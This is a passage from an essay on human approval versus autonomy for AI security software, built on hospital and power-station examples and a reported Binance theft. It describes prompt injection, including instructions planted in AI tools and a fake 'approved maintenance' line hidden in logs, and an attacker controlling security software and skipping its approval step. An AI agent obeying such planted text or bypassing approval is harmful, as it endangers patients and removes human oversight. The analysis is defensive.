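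The 54% is the share of analysts in Bono's trial who accepted a wrong "malicious" verdict about an email. Analysts in the trial also rejected 12% of the correct "malicious" verdicts. If the ward's reviewer rejected correct verdicts at that rate, six real attacks would go on to do 500 units of harm each. That would cancel most of the reviewer's remaining advantage over the software, even after allowing for the ward keeping its display in those six cases. Reviewing an isolation is different from reviewing an email, and an analyst who has spoken to the ward should do better. But a hospital can't assume that its reviewers belong in the second row of the table. If drills show that they approve nearly everything, the hospital should give them better information or fewer cases. If neither helps, it should remove the approval step and narrow what the software may do.

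### Harms that don't fit on one scale

The calculation depends on units of harm, but nobody can say how many stolen records are as bad as one missed cardiac arrest. A hospital can avoid part of this problem by asking how many real attacks the software would have to stop early to justify one false isolation of a particular machine. The answer is C ÷ H, which is four for the ward workstation in the example. For the laptop, stopping one real attack early would justify fifty false isolations. Nurses and security staff can debate these ratios without assigning a value to a life.

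The nurses and security staff may still disagree about when to isolate the workstation. If the nurses think a false isolation does 800 units of harm and the security staff think it does 50, the nurses' threshold for isolating it is a 94% chance of attack and the security staff's is 50%. Both groups would leave it connected at a 9% chance and isolate it at 97%. Only cases between the two thresholds need a decision from somebody senior.

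Averages also don't show who would be harmed. The eight patients without bedside alarms would bear nearly all the risk of a false isolation, while the whole hospital benefits from stopping an attack. Some people would therefore ban automatic isolation of the workstation while any patient depends on it. A ban is easy to understand and test, and nobody has to estimate p. However, it would also apply when an attack is certain and about to reach the ventilators, so the ban needs an exception and a named person who can use it.

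### How could an attacker exploit the rule?

Attackers can change the chance of a real attack, which this section has so far treated as fixed. An intruder who learns that the hospital's software isolates a workstation after 40 unusual connections can make that many deliberately, so that the software cuts off a ward's monitoring. An attacker can get accounts locked in the same way, and can do it at the worst time, such as during a boiler emergency.

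Under the rule, a staged alert counts as false even though an attacker caused it, because isolating the machine is what the attacker wants. Suppose 85 of 100 high-scoring alerts about the ward workstation come from attacks that isolation would stop. That share is above the threshold of 0.80, so the software isolates the machine. If attackers add ten staged alerts, the share drops to 85 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.77 and the software should wait. Staff won't be able to detect this from past records in time, because the first staged alerts will look like real ones. The better defence is to choose an automatic action that attackers gain little from triggering, such as a block that leaves the heart signals alone.

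An attacker can also stage false alarms in preparation for a real attack. After a week of pointless isolations, analysts may release the workstation without checking it, and the attacker can then start the real attack.

Attackers can also target the people who grant overrides. Kutscher reports that phone calls in which the attacker poses as someone else were the second most common way into an organisation in 2025, at 11% of intrusions, while email phishing had fallen to 6%. Some groups call IT help desks and persuade staff to bypass multi-factor login. A caller could similarly pretend to be the ward nurse and beg an analyst to reconnect a workstation. The analyst couldn't judge the call by its urgency, because a real nurse would sound equally desperate. Steve Akers, security chief of the healthcare consultancy Clearwater, warns that a familiar voice no longer proves identity, because AI can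 clone it. In *When Attackers Bring AI, Healthcare Security Needs a Human in the Loop*, he recommends confirming anything that involves credentials or patient data through a second, independent channel.

An AI agent may be open to a similar trick. CrowdStrike found that attackers had planted malicious instructions in AI tools at more than 90 organisations so that the tools would produce commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike doesn't describe these as security tools, but a security agent has to read emails, file names and logs, some of which an attacker can write. An attacker might hide a line in a log claiming that the 40 connections are approved maintenance. That line would have no effect on a playbook that only compares a score with 90, which is one advantage of crude rules.

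### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, with help from one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI has blamed the theft on a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* gives the company's account.

The attackers prepared for months. In June a developer on the team that handles Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a program that hackers had tampered with. Binance discovered this later, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September another engineer ran malicious code after a fake job interview. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they began stealing. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four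 minutes, and were still taking other currencies nearly four hours after the first theft, even though Binance had moved to suspend withdrawals.

Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells software for spotting suspicious video calls, considers the AI tool the only new part of the Binance hack. He says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were classic ones and that "none of it required a model".

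Binance described the tool only as internal, so the theft is not an example of attackers taking over security software. Security software would be more useful to an attacker, though, because it often has permission to isolate machines and lock accounts throughout an organisation. An attacker who controlled it could lock out every nurse at once or exempt their own computer from monitoring. An approval step inside the same software wouldn't help, because the attacker could skip it. This is another reason to put the limits in other equipment, such as the sign-in server.

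The case also gives some support to both sides of the argument about speed. Four minutes is too short for most human reviews, and automatically blocking a very large transfer would have done little harm compared with the loss. But the attackers had used the AI tool nine days earlier, and a person who noticed that and had an afternoon to investigate might have prevented the whole theft.

### Approval, limits or full autonomy?

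Hardly anyone argues that a human should approve every security action. Durbin comes close in SecurityWeek, recommending a human in the loop as the default for any AI that can act on an organisation's systems or data. But he accepts automated containment in the first few seconds of an attack, provided that the software hands over to a person when its confidence drops or the stakes rise. Universal approval is hard to justify for an office laptop, where a false isolation does so little harm that waiting for a person is almost never worthwhile. Reviewing such cases also fills the analyst's day, which makes careful attention to a ward workstation less likely. Human approval works best for rare and harmful actions, where the reviewer can learn something new by calling the ward or control room.

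Full autonomy has even fewer serious defenders. Durbin describes sales pitches for systems that will clean up a company's security while the customer goes for coffee. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike urge security teams to move faster than attackers, and Palo Alto Networks wants them to contain threats "at machine speed". Neither company proposes removing the team. Fein calls software that makes every decision the "ultimate hands-off approach" and doubts that security staff will ever want it without at least an overview of what it does and why.

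If attacks run in seconds and reviewers approve everything, a human in the loop makes matters worse, as the table of 100 alerts shows. This is a reasonable argument for full autonomy, but removing a bad reviewer doesn't give the software the facts it lacks about the ward. Full autonomy also gives an attacker the most to gain from deceiving or taking control of the software. When the software goes wrong, people have to repair the damage, probably without having followed what it was doing.

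Most writers on the question favour a middle position, in which software acts alone within authorised limits and refers everything else to a person. Akers argues that hospitals should automate detection and response where speed matters, and keep human judgement for identity checks, financial approvals and access to clinical data. The principle is sound, but the list doesn't cover isolating a ward's monitoring workstation, which involves no identity check, payment or patient record. The American and allied agencies that advise plants take a more cautious version of the same position.

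Automatic action within limits fails when the list of protected machines goes out of date or the limits gradually widen. It also doesn't specify what should happen when the software requests approval and nobody answers. At the power station, the account should stay unlocked while the boiler's water level is falling, because the safety instrumented system can still protect the boiler if the person at the console is an intruder.

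The ward has no such backstop at 02:40, but it could use the rule to create one. The software blocks the 40 connections and asks both the analyst and the nurse to respond. It asks the nurse only whether all eight patients now have portable monitors, which the nurse can check by walking round the beds, and not whether the workstation is under attack. Once the nurse confirms that they do, isolating the workstation by mistake would do far less harm, so the software may isolate it at a lower probability of attack, even if the analyst never answers.
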